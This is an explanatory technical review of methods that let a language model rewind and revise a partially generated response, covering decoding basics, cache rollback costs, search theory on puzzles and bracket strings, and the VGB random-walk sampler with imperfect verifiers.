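# Rewinding and revising partial generations: how a language model can correct a response before it is finished

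## Why a model cannot take back its words, and what a rewind adds

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each new token depends on all those before it. Ordinarily, nothing removes a token once the model has written it. Rewinding is a family of methods for removing tokens already written. A checker judges the unfinished response, and if it finds a fault, the software returns to an earlier point and the model continues from there. Researchers also call this backtracking or rolling back. They have applied it to unsafe answers, program code, puzzles and mathematics, and there is a smaller body of theoretical work on when it can help at all.

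### How a model writes

The model's input at each step is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the response so far. The model computes a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) stresses that this next-token distribution is all the model supplies. Picking a token from it is a separate step. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.45 comes up in about 45% of draws. A temperature setting can sharpen or flatten the distribution before the draw, and most chat systems also cut off the least likely tokens. The chosen token then joins the prefix, and the cycle repeats.

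Neither greedy choice nor sampling looks ahead. Greedy choice can miss the most probable response, because a high-probability first token may lead only to low-probability continuations. Sampling from the full distribution will eventually draw an implausible token, and the model then conditions on it. In an example from Aboulalaâ, implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, so the chance of never drawing one over 500 tokens is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million. Cutting off the tail of the distribution prevents most of these draws, but it doesn't prevent the model from choosing a token that looks plausible and is wrong.

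### What an early mistake does to the rest

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered that it is not, and justified this by factoring it as 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not.

On three sets of 500 questions, GPT-4 and ChatGPT opened with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before doing any reasoning. Once a response begins with "No", the model is likely to continue by defending that answer. When the models were shown their own false claims in a fresh session, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%. Raising the temperature barely changed the error rates. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the wrong answers sharply, but about 95% of the remaining wrong answers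 still came with false supporting claims. These models date from 2023, and their error rates are out of date. The 87% matters for rewinding because it shows that GPT-4 could often detect its error but had no way to go back and correct it.

More recently, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. They then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect with a clean record, got worse when it contained errors. Deleting the earlier record helped. So did training a model to reason at length before it answers, and the "thinking" versions of the Qwen3 models held steady even when every earlier total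 was wrong. The planted errors were in earlier turns rather than earlier in the same response, but both are part of the prefix the model continues from. These results give some experimental reason to remove a mistake rather than merely continue past it for models that answer directly, though the reason is weaker for thinking models.

Sinha and colleagues also give the usual calculation for long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p and no error is repaired, all t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, 100 steps succeed about 37% of the time. If a checker catches 90% of faults as soon as they occur, never raises a false alarm, and sends the model back to redo the faulty step, the 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time, and the model writes about 1% more text. Real checkers are worse than this and faults often surface late, but the calculation shows why rewinding is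 appealing.

### The choices behind any rewind

A rewind returns generation to an earlier prefix and starts again from there. Every method must specify who or what detects the fault, how far back to go, what information to keep from the failed attempt, and what the reader sees in the meantime.

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives a very simple working example, a sampler built to keep stock phrases out of machine-written fiction. After each token, a string matcher scans the text for phrases on a ban list. When it finds one, the software goes back to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability by a set factor, and draws again. The sampler keeps almost nothing from the failed attempt except the lowered probability. If the same token is drawn again, the sampler accepts it, which prevents an endless loop and preserves words the text needs. In an essay on tapestry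 weaving, for example, "Tapestry" might start with a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token with 0.0005. After a hundredfold cut, "Tapestry" is still about twenty times likelier than the other token, and it stays. Readers may glimpse a banned phrase unless the software holds text back until the matcher has checked it.

The detector can do much more than match strings. *IterGen* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) lets the user write a short program that inspects the draft, for instance to check that a table named in a database query exists. The system steps back by units of grammar, such as a word, a sentence or a column name, so the user doesn't have to count tokens. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same idea to a model's calls to outside tools. It discards only the tokens after the last valid piece of the call, such as one argument.

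It is often hard to choose how far to go back, since an error can become apparent well after the place where it arose. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026), a study of code generation, uses syntax and execution checks to decide whether to go back. If the checks don't identify a usable place to return to, or the model keeps failing there, the system returns to the statement containing the token the model was least certain about.

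Greedy decoding always picks the same next token after the same prefix, so a rewind that keeps no record of the rejected tokens reproduces the error exactly. To make a repeat less likely, Ugare and colleagues multiply the probability of a rejected token by (1 − γ)^α, where γ is a small penalty and α is the number of times the process has abandoned that token.

### Four things that go by the name of backtracking

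Papers use "backtracking" for procedures that differ in what happens to the faulty text.

| | When it happens | Faulty text in the model's context | Faulty text in the final reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewind | during the response | gone | gone |
| Retraction | during the response | stays | gone |
| Written backtracking | during the response | stays | stays, unless the service hides the reasoning |
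| Post-hoc revision | after the response is complete | usually stays, as the draft under review | gone, if the revision catches it |

After a true rewind, the model continues from the earlier prefix as if the failed attempt had never happened, except for any information the method keeps from it.

Retraction looks the same to the reader. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the prime-number test, note that there is "no taking back tokens". They trained models to produce a special reset token after an unsafe opening. The software removes everything up to that token before the user gets the reply, but the unsafe text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement. The researchers think this can help the model write something safer. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors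 in the context lead to more errors. The difference may be that the reset token marks the earlier text as rejected, whereas nothing marked the planted totals as wrong.

In written backtracking, the model writes that it was wrong and tries another way. *The Value Axis* (2026) searches for phrases such as "Wait", "Hold on", "Actually" and "Let me try again", and finds them in 1,584 of 4,550 attempts at problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The count is rough because "Actually" can also open a sentence that corrects nothing.

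In post-hoc revision, the model finishes a response, a critic (which may be the same model) reads it, and the model rewrites it. The model therefore cannot correct a mistake in the third token until it has generated the whole response, however well the rewriting works.

Best-of-N writes N complete responses independently and keeps the one that scores best, so it never returns to the middle of any of them. Beam search extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable few at each step. It never goes back to one it has dropped, so *TreeCoder* (2025) classes it as a method without backtracking.

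### What does the checking

A process verifier scores an unfinished response. It can be a classifier, a test, a trained function or the model itself. One example is a syntax check that runs after each line of a program. An outcome verifier scores only the finished response, as a test suite does when it runs the completed program. Only a process verifier can trigger a rewind mid-response, and the timing matters. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents a safety filter that reads output token by token, so it grades the filter's first alarm on each unsafe response as on time, late or missed.

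A value function is a process verifier that gives the expected final reward if the model continues from a given prefix. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability and earns a reward of 1 if the finished string contains no c. With ten letters left to write, a prefix with no c has a value of (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.017, while any prefix that contains a c has a value of 0.

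With exact values, a model would not need to rewind to sample good responses. It could multiply each candidate token's probability by the value of the prefix that token would create, renormalise and sample, and its responses would follow the desired distribution exactly. But exact values are usually intractable to compute, so researchers train an approximation on the rewards of sampled completions. The approximation's errors can grow with the length of the response.

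### Why going back is cheaper than starting over

For every token a model processes, each attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, that it uses again when processing later tokens. (This "value" is unrelated to a value function.) Serving software stores these vectors in a key-value cache so that each new step has to process only the newest token. The cache is large even for a small model. *Building py-kvcache* (Kanichai, De Matteis and Trivedi, 2026) reports 112 KiB per token for Llama 3.2 3B, or 8.75 GiB for a context of 80,000 tokens.

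A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a checker rejects the last 100 tokens of a 500-token draft, the stored vectors for the first 400 remain valid, so the rewind only has to delete the last 100 entries. Restarting from the prompt means generating the 400 good tokens again, one at a time, and with sampling, the new ones may be worse. The model can instead take the 400 tokens as part of a new prompt and process them in one pass, but the attention work in that pass grows with the square of the length. Ugare and colleagues avoid this pass by updating the cache whenever generation moves forward or back.

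The saving depends on the model's design, and designs are changing. According to *DASC* (2026), hybrid architectures now underpin open-weight models with trillions of parameters, including Qwen3.8 and Kimi-K3. Many of their layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that each new token overwrites. According to *HiState* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the summary at token 5 cannot be recovered from the summary at token 7. The software has to save copies along the way, go back to the nearest earlier one and recompute the tokens in between. For the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B, saving a copy every 1,024 tokens over a 32,000-token context takes about 1.6 GB in total, more than the 1.1 GB of the key-value cache. *HiState* estimates that loading one copy takes under a millisecond from main memory and about 11 milliseconds from disk.

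When a new prompt shares its beginning with the last one, the open-source program llama.cpp handles the two designs differently. According to *Tandem* (2026), it cuts the cache of a pure attention model at the right position, but restores the newest usable copy for a hybrid. Rewinding a hybrid is therefore still practical, but it requires planning ahead and memory for the saved copies.

Unlike models that write left to right, diffusion language models can revise tokens they have already generated. This makes caching difficult, because any change to the response can make its stored vectors out of date. *Archer* (2026) therefore recomputes the whole response at every step and reuses only the vectors for the prompt.

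### What a rewind costs

The most obvious drawback of rewinding is that it discards tokens the model has already generated. Paech and colleagues found that writing speed fell by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. They call these worst cases, and part of the slowdown came from software that wrote in chunks and checked only at the end of each. A fair comparison with other methods must also count the discarded tokens. A method that discards 500 tokens while producing a 500-token answer has generated 1,000, the same number as best-of-2 with answers of that length.

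Verifier calls take time too. *SentGuard* (2026), a safety filter that works sentence by sentence, takes 36 milliseconds per call, and its average test response has 160 tokens in 16 chunks. One check at the end adds 36 milliseconds. Stopping to check after every chunk adds 16 × 36, or 576 milliseconds. If each check runs while the model writes the next chunk, the added delay is only 36 milliseconds, as long as the model writes no faster than about 280 tokens a second. These figures assume that the filter finds nothing wrong. If it flags a chunk, overlapping also wastes whatever the model wrote during the check.

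A user notices the delay before the first lasting word, the first one that no later rewind or retraction removes. With the reset token, that word arrived about one second later on average, on prompts that Zhang and colleagues chose to provoke unsafe answers.

Chat services usually stream text to the screen as the model writes it, so the reader may already have seen a sentence that the model later deletes. To hide its rewinds, a system must buffer at least as much text as it might delete, so longer rewinds mean a longer wait. Microsoft's asynchronous content filter for its Azure OpenAI Service avoids this wait by returning text immediately without buffering it, but the user may then read a passage before the filter flags it.

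## Rewinding with a reliable checker: bracket strings and the least search needed

The savings from rewinding depend on how often steps fail, how many steps the task has and how reliable the checker is. Theorists usually start by assuming a perfect checker, to find the most that rewinding could save.

### A chain in which any error is fatal

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) models generation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a partial solution, and at each step the model extends it. A rewinding algorithm may extend any state it has already seen. The paper measures the algorithm's efficiency by the number of states the model generates before reaching the target.

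The simplest example has n steps in a row. Each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 1/2, and a failure leads to a dead end. A rewinding algorithm goes back to the last good state and retries until the step succeeds, which takes two attempts per step on average, or 2n for the whole chain. Without rewinding, a run gets through all n steps with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it takes 2ⁿ runs on average to get one that succeeds.

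With n = 10, rewinding takes 20 generations on average, and restarting takes 1,024 runs. If the system writes all ten steps of every run before checking it, restarting takes 10,240 generations. If it checks each step and abandons the run at the first error, the average falls to 2¹¹ − 2, or 2,046. Early detection therefore cuts the number of generations by a factor of about five, and keeping the good steps cuts it by another factor of about a hundred.

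Rewinding helps more when steps fail half the time than when they rarely fail. With the 99% steps of the earlier calculation, a task of 100 steps takes about 101 generations with rewinding and about 173 with a restart at each error. A task of 1,000 steps takes about 1,010 with rewinding and 2.3 million with restarts. Rewinding therefore makes little difference on short tasks that the model does well, but a large one when a run without errors is unlikely.

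### Why the best search is narrow

In most tasks, partial solutions differ in how close they are to the answer, not just in whether they can still reach it. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that, even in these tasks, a search with perfect information doesn't need to keep several partial solutions going at once.

Let O(x) be the expected number of steps from state x to the target under the best possible strategy. The optimal algorithm stores only the state with the lowest O so far and extends it. If the new state has a lower O, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the algorithm discards it and extends the stored state again. The resulting search tree is a caterpillar, a single path with twigs one step long.

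The expected cost follows a recursion:

O(x) = (1 + Σ P(x,y) · O(y)) / P(x,L)

Here L is the set of states better than x, the sum runs over the states y in L, P(x,y) is the probability that extending x gives y, and P(x,L) is the total probability that extending x gives a state in L. In the chain above, the only better state is the next one, so O(x) = (1 + ½ · O(next)) / ½ = 2 + O(next). Over n steps, this adds up to 2n.

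The recursion also shows that the best strategy sometimes discards usable work. Suppose that extending x gives state A with probability 0.2, state B with probability 0.2, and a useless state otherwise. A is 5 steps from the target on average and B is 12. Accepting only A takes (1 + 0.2 × 5) / 0.2 = 10 steps on average, while accepting either one takes (1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 12) / 0.4 = 11. The algorithm should therefore discard B even though B can still lead to the target, but a checker that can only tell live states from dead ones would keep it.

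The proof first shows that only the set of states seen so far matters, not their order, because any strategy that works after one history works equally well after another containing the same states. It then uses induction, from the largest sets down. Suppose the algorithm has seen a set S, and its best move is to extend a state a until it gets a new state g. By the induction hypothesis, the best plan from that point starts at a single state and never branches. If that state is g for every possible g, the whole plan from a is a caterpillar. If for some g the best plan starts at an older state b, then g didn't help, and since b was already in S, the algorithm could have started from b at once and lost nothing.

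All of this requires exact values of O. With exact values, new states provide no information about old ones, so the algorithm never needs to reconsider a state it has passed over. Software can compute O for a small chain by working outwards from the target, much as Dijkstra's algorithm finds shortest paths, but a language model's chain has far too many states for this.

A month earlier, *Markov Chains with Rewinding* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and colleagues, 2026) studied the harder case in which the algorithm sees only a signal from each state, such as its colour. Rewinding then also helps the algorithm find out where the process is. Two starting states can look identical to an observer who only watches the process run forward, but the observer can tell them apart by returning to the same point many times and comparing what follows. The paper traces the general idea to much older methods, including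 the common practice of restarting a randomised algorithm that is taking too long.

### Game of 24 and crosswords

The paper that proves the theorem also tests a practical version against a well-known search method on the Game of 24. The player gets four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, and must combine them by arithmetic to make 24, here as (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

The older method is *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 proposes ways to combine two of the numbers, then rates each result as sure, likely or impossible to reach 24. The software keeps the best five partial solutions and repeats the process until one number is left. This solved 74% of 100 fairly hard puzzles, compared with 4% when GPT-4 reasoned straight through and 49% when it had 100 independent tries at each puzzle and any correct one counted. About 60% of the straight-through attempts had already failed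 after the first step, or about three words. This version of Tree of Thoughts never rewinds, because it permanently drops everything outside the best five, as beam search does.

The caterpillar algorithm needs exact values of O, which nobody can supply for GPT-4, so Azarmehr and colleagues tested a program in which GPT-4 rates each partial solution. The software then randomly picks one to extend, with probability proportional to e raised to minus the estimated remaining cost. It usually extends the most promising state, but it can return to any earlier one. With up to 15 steps per run, the program solved 81% of the same 100 puzzles, using an average of 15,300 tokens, including prompts. With up to 10 steps, it solved 78% using 14,200 tokens. They report 74% and 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts.

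The advantage is less clear than it looks from those numbers. The new method solved seven more puzzles, but it had two runs at each and got credit if either succeeded, while Tree of Thoughts had one. The researchers argue that this is fair because Tree of Thoughts explores more widely within its single run. The new method also stops as soon as it finds a solution, whereas Tree of Thoughts finishes each layer, and Yao and colleagues had already suggested stopping early as an easy saving. They also reported only about 6,900 tokens per puzzle for their 74%, so the two papers must use different counting methods, and the 20% saving holds only on the newer paper's count.

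The game may also suit narrow searches unusually well. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) applies a test from classical planning that discards any state containing nothing new, and finds that a search could discard 88.2% of the game's states on average. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a success rate of 100%, compared with the 81% above, for a method that works forward from the four numbers and backward from 24. Newer models do better than GPT-4 without any outside search, but the game was still hard for them in 2025. On a different set of puzzles, *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) reports 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% for OpenAI's o3 and 47% for DeepSeek R1.

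Crosswords are a better test of going back, because a wrong word blocks the words that cross it. For 5 × 5 puzzles, Yao and colleagues used a version of Tree of Thoughts that rewinds. It fills in the most promising clue, and if GPT-4 rates any remaining clue as impossible, it returns to the previous grid and tries another word. This version got 60% of words right and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got 20% of words right and solved one puzzle, but it was also limited to 20 steps rather than 100.

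The crosswords also show how false alarms can hurt a search. GPT-4 did not recognise some rare words, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum", so it rejected correct grids. With this check switched off, the search came across the right solution to three puzzles the full method had failed to solve in 100 steps. But it did worse overall, getting only 41.5% of words right.

With 20 steps, Azarmehr and colleagues' method got 50% of words right and solved 3 of the 20 puzzles. Tree of Thoughts with the same number of steps got 39.5% of words right and solved one puzzle, using about 10% more tokens. Tree of Thoughts with its full 100 steps still does better than both 20-step runs.

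### A checker that answers yes or no

Assuming that a checker knows the expected number of remaining steps is demanding. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) make a simpler assumption in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*. Their process verifier determines only whether a prefix has any continuation that would satisfy the rules of the task.

With such a verifier, a system can use tokenwise rejection sampling. The model draws a token and the verifier checks the new prefix. If the verifier rejects it, the software deletes that token and the model draws another. Botta and colleagues measure efficiency by query complexity, the expected number of times the system calls the model. Suppose the only acceptable answer is a string of D zeros, and the model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. Checking only complete strings takes D × 2ᴰ calls on average, while checking every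 token takes 2D. For D = 10, the averages are 10,240 and 20, the same as in the chain.

They also prove that some tasks are very hard without a process verifier. One proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose items whose weights add up to a given total. Checking a finished choice is easy, but finding one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. A perfect process verifier makes the task easy for the model, which only has to avoid choices the verifier rejects. This saves model calls, but the verifier must then determine whether a partial choice can still reach the total, which is the original hard problem.

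In another of their constructions, the model writes D binary digits, which must contain an even number of ones. It generates the first D − 1 digits at random, then always adds a last digit that makes the count odd, unless the earlier digits match one secret string. Finding that string takes on the order of 2ᴰ⁻¹ calls. A verifier based only on the rule doesn't help, because every unfinished string has some even completion, even if the model would never produce it. A useful checker may therefore need information about the model as well as the rules.

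### How far back to go

The bracket experiment shows the same problem in a trained model. A string of brackets is balanced if every bracket closes in the right order, so "[()]" is balanced and "([)]" is not. Botta and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on balanced strings of 32 brackets, most of them round. They then gave it prefixes of 25 to 31 brackets, most of them square, and collected 441 cases where it made a mistake. From each case they kept the sequence up to, but not including, the first wrong bracket.

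Sampling again from these prefixes gave a correct string only 33.1% of the time, and greedy decoding did about the same, at 33.4%. Deleting one more bracket before letting the model continue raised accuracy to 36.6%, deleting two more raised it to 43.8%, four to 59.1% and eight to 79.0%.

These prefixes were all still valid, so a perfect yes-or-no verifier would have accepted them. The model had reached an unfamiliar arrangement of brackets that it handled badly, and rewinding further let it take a more familiar route. But part of the gain may have come from deleting some of the opening, which a rewind of 8 always did because the openings already contained at least 25 of the 32 brackets. In a chat system, that would amount to changing the user's question.

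In practice something has to decide when to rewind. The researchers trained a very small verifier, a single linear layer that reads the model's internal activations, on 792 labelled strings. It told correct prefixes from incorrect ones 93% of the time. When it raises an alarm, the software deletes the last B tokens, and the model rewrites those positions greedily before it returns to sampling. A quota limits the number of rewinds per response. On the same difficult prefixes, both a larger quota and a longer rewind helped:

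| Rewinds allowed | Delete 2 tokens | Delete 4 tokens | Delete 6 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 0.634 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.518 | 0.762 | 0.921 |

The researchers had chosen these prefixes because the model failed on them, and the gain was smaller on 10,000 new prefixes. Allowing up to four rewinds of 4 tokens reduced errors from 240 to 179 when the least likely tokens were cut off, and from 462 to 200 when they were not. In all 225 of the remaining errors that the researchers examined, the system had already used all its allowed rewinds, so more rewinds might have fixed some of them.

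Rewinding reduced errors in this test only when the model rewrote the deleted positions greedily. When it sampled them afresh instead, it made 246 errors, slightly more than with no rewinding. Botta and colleagues had added the greedy step because they suspected that unlikely prefixes cause mistakes, and this result supports that suspicion.

### From brackets to code

The same method helped less on a more realistic task. Botta and colleagues asked CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write test cases for a short Python function that appends an item to a list. They measured the share of requested test cases that were correct and distinct. Ordinary sampling with the best settings scored 0.660, and rewinding with a trained verifier scored 0.714. The standard error of the first figure is 0.042, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

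The two budgets were close to equal, since rewinding used only about 3% more model calls. Writing two candidates for each line and keeping the better one took about the same compute and scored 0.684. With eight candidates per line, the score fell to 0.559, with three times the compute. When the function had a misleading name, such as "add", rewinding's score barely changed, at 0.710, while ordinary sampling's dropped to 0.606.

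A rule-based verifier that recognised every error scored 0.719, hardly better than the trained one. A verifier that gave random answers scored 0.663. The verifier's accuracy therefore mattered, but by this point CodeLlama itself was the main limit. Using the quota sparingly also helped. Rewinding only when the verifier's predicted probability of an error was fairly high scored 0.714, compared with 0.676 for rewinding on any prefix the verifier rated more likely wrong than right.

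Longer rewinds helped a lot with brackets but brought no benefit here. Deleting 10 tokens scored 0.622 and deleting 4 scored 0.639 under matching sampling settings, a difference well within the error. In code, a mistake in one test case may have little to do with the lines before it, and rewriting good text gives the model new chances to make mistakes. The right distance depends on where the mistake began, so no fixed number of tokens will suit every task.

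### When the checker is slightly wrong

Both theories assume a checker that nobody has for open-ended text. Azarmehr and colleagues therefore study the case where the algorithm has only estimates of O(x), and their results depend on the kind of error in those estimates.

Suppose first that the errors are random and independent, so the algorithm can query the checker repeatedly about the same state and get a fresh estimate each time. It can divide the estimates into groups, average each group and take the median of the averages. It then moves to a new state only if that state appears better by at least half a step. An algorithm that ignores smaller improvements still needs at most twice the optimal number of steps. If the noise has scale λ, the total computation, including the estimates, grows roughly as λ² · O(x₀) · log O(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state. This is more computation than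 a perfect checker would require, but it is still practical in principle.

Errors that an adversary chooses are much worse, even when each one is small. The proof uses a large tree with the target at one of its tips. Near the root, the adversary makes all states at the same depth look equally promising, so the algorithm has to search a large share of the branches there before the estimates become useful. For example, if each state has 1,024 neighbours and the target is 300 levels down, the search takes about 307,000 steps with exact values. If the adversary can introduce errors of up to 10%, the estimates give no guidance in the first 3 levels, which leaves about 1,024³, or 1.07 billion, branches to search. If the target is ten times deeper, the search with exact values takes ten times as many steps, but the number of branches rises to about 1,024³⁰, which is too many to search.

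Real checkers' errors are neither adversarial nor independent. If GPT-4 lacks information about the word "agend", asking it three times will probably produce the same wrong verdict each time. Averaging reduces random variation in a model's judgements but doesn't correct its consistent mistakes.

With such a checker, the caterpillar's narrowness becomes a weakness. In *Beyond the Frontier*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) studied mathematical reasoning guided by a process reward model, a verifier trained to score each step. They point out that a search that always extends the highest-scoring prefixes never goes back further than the parents of the newest ones, even if it stores everything it has written. This is optimal when the values are exact, but when the scores are noisy, a wrong prefix with too high a score can block a correct one indefinitely.

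Their remedy is to draw a random subset of all the stored prefixes and extend the best ones in that subset, so that an overrated prefix is sometimes left out. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.7% and reduced the average number of tokens from about 18,500 to 16,300. A second method samples prefixes in proportion to their adjusted scores. It reached 53.8% when it could return to old prefixes and 51.1% when it could not, using about 17,300 tokens in both cases.

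These methods need to find only one good answer. Rohatgi and colleagues also rewind at random, but they attempt the harder task of sampling good answers in the right proportions with a faulty verifier.

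## Rewinding when the checker errs: the VGB random walk

Some systems need many different good answers, in roughly the proportions the model would produce on its own. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore treat generation as a sampling problem. Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), lengthens or shortens the draft at random, with probabilities that depend on a process verifier's estimates. Errors in those estimates slow VGB down, but under certain conditions they do not change the proportions of the complete responses it eventually produces.

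### The target distribution

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the unmodified model, called the base model, writes the complete response y to the prompt x. Let τ(x, y) be a non-negative weight that depends on the reward. The target distribution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · τ(x, y)

where ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. If τ is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest, the target is the base model's own distribution with the unacceptable responses removed. For graded rewards the usual choice is τ = exp(r/β), where r is the reward and a smaller β concentrates the target on the best responses. Reinforcement learning aims at the same distribution when it maximises reward with a penalty for drifting away from the base model.

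The base probabilities matter because a system that only maximises reward could repeat itself, for example by answering every request for a software test with the same valid test.

Here the value V of a prefix is the average of τ over the base model's completions of that prefix. With exact values, rewinding is unnecessary, because sampling each next token with probability π(token | prefix) · V(new prefix) / V(old prefix) produces exactly the target distribution. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole response cancels the intermediate values, since each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and leaves π(y | x) · τ(x, y) / V(empty response).

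### How small errors grow

When the estimates contain errors, this cancellation fails. At each step the software rescales by the average estimate over the possible next tokens, and this average no longer equals the estimate for the current prefix. These mismatches compound over the course of the response.

Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the three-letter model described earlier, which must avoid the letter c. Suppose the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the prefix ends in a. Forward-only sampling, which uses the estimates but never goes back, then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. For ε = 0.1 that is 52.4%, which hardly matters for one letter. Over 10,000 letters, however, forward-only sampling produces about 5,240 a's, while the target distribution gives about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Almost every response therefore has far more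 a's than a typical one from the target. None contains a c, so checking the finished responses for that letter would not reveal the error.

The general result is about total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In this example, this distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H, where H is the length, until it levels off at a constant.

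In their second example, the verifier's estimate for each prefix is the true value of the prefix one digit shorter. The base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, and each 1 multiplies the response's weight by e, about 2.72, so the target contains 73% ones. When the model chooses a digit, both options have the same estimate, so forward-only sampling gets no guidance and writes only 50% ones. The estimate reflects each choice one digit later, when the model can use it only by going back.

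Errors do not build up in this way if the estimates are the exact values for a slightly different reward. The cancellation then works again, and the error in the output does not grow with length. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, but an "implicit" value function, computed from the ratio between a second model's probabilities and the base model's, is consistent by construction. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why implicit values seem to guide individual tokens better than values trained directly.

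### The walk

All possible prefixes form a tree. The empty response is the root, each prefix's children are one token longer, and the complete responses are the leaves. Forward-only sampling always moves down this tree. VGB can also move up. At each prefix it assigns these weights:

- for each child, the base probability of the added token times the estimated value of the child
- for the parent, the estimated value of the current prefix

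It then picks one of these neighbours with probability proportional to its weight. It can only move down from the root and up from a complete response. For complete responses, it uses the true τ where available.

VGB adds only the parent's weight to forward-only sampling. The bracket method of Botta and colleagues needed an alarm threshold, a rewind distance and a quota, but VGB's estimates determine when it goes back. A long rewind is several upward moves in a row. With exact values, the children's weights add up to the value of the current prefix, so the walk goes up half the time from every unfinished draft. It goes up more often when the current estimate is high compared with the estimates for what comes next.

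This lets VGB use information that arrives late. In the delayed example, the walk goes back with probability 0.65 after writing a 0 and 0.41 after writing a 1. It therefore removes more zeros than ones, even though the estimates did not favor either digit when it was written.

The theoretical version also stays where it is with probability 1/2 at each step, which lets its distribution settle. Every move changes the draft's length by one token, so if the walk always moved, the length would be even after an even number of steps and odd after an odd number. The distribution would then alternate forever.

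### Why an error in the middle cancels

In the three-letter model with H = 2, the true values of "a" and "b" are both 2/3, because two of the three continuations of each are acceptable. The true value of "c" is 0. Suppose the verifier overestimates the value of "a" as 1 and gets everything else right.

At the root, "a" has weight 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 and "b" has weight 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. Forward-only sampling therefore starts with "a" 60% of the time, so 60% of its responses are "aa" or "ab", compared with a target of 50%.

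VGB also enters "a" too often, but it leaves too often as well. At "a" the parent has weight 1, while "aa" and "ab" have weight 1/3 each. When the walk moves, it goes up with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6, compared with 0.5 under the exact value. These are the shares of time that it spends at each prefix in the long run:

| Prefix | Exact values | "a" inflated to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1/4 | 5/18 |
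| a | 1/4 | 5/18 |
| b | 1/4 | 4/18 |
| Each of aa, ab, ba, bb | 1/16 | 1/18 |

The error increases the time spent on unfinished drafts, but the four complete responses remain equally likely.

Each link in the tree has a weight equal to the base probability of its longer prefix times that prefix's estimated value. VGB chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to these weights, so inflating the estimate for "a" makes moves from the root to "a" and from "a" back to the root both more likely. In the long run, the time VGB spends at any prefix is proportional to the total weight of its links. A complete response has only one link, with weight π(y | x) · τ(x, y), which does not depend on any intermediate estimate.

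An error in the final reward would not cancel. If the estimates for complete responses are wrong by up to a factor of κ, the output probabilities can be wrong by up to a factor of κ². This error does not grow with length either, but running the walk longer does not remove it.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that the true reward weight τ is available for complete responses and that every estimate for an unfinished prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. VGB runs for on the order of H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ) steps, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. It then holds a complete response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Given that it does, the response's distribution is within δ of the target in total variation distance. If the estimates are off by a factor of two, the bound on the number of steps is sixteen times what it would be with exact estimates,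 regardless of response length.

The first part of the proof bounds the share of long-run time that the walk spends at complete responses. With exact values, the links at each depth of the tree have the same total weight, so this share is 1/(2H), and errors reduce it by at most a constant factor. The second part shows that the walk cannot get trapped in a branch, because the link leading up out of any branch has at least a fraction of order 1/H of the branch's total weight. A standard result on Markov chains then gives a time of about H² steps. Similarly, a random walk along a line takes about H² steps to drift a distance of H.

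A run ends at a complete response only about once in H attempts, so getting one takes on the order of H³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at complete responses reduces this to H², which the researchers think may be the limit for algorithms of this kind. That is far better than restarting, which takes exponentially many steps, but for 1,000 tokens H² is still a million. VGB can also move by blocks of text. With 20 blocks of 50 tokens, H is 20 and H² is 400, though each step may need more draws because a good block is rarer than a good token.

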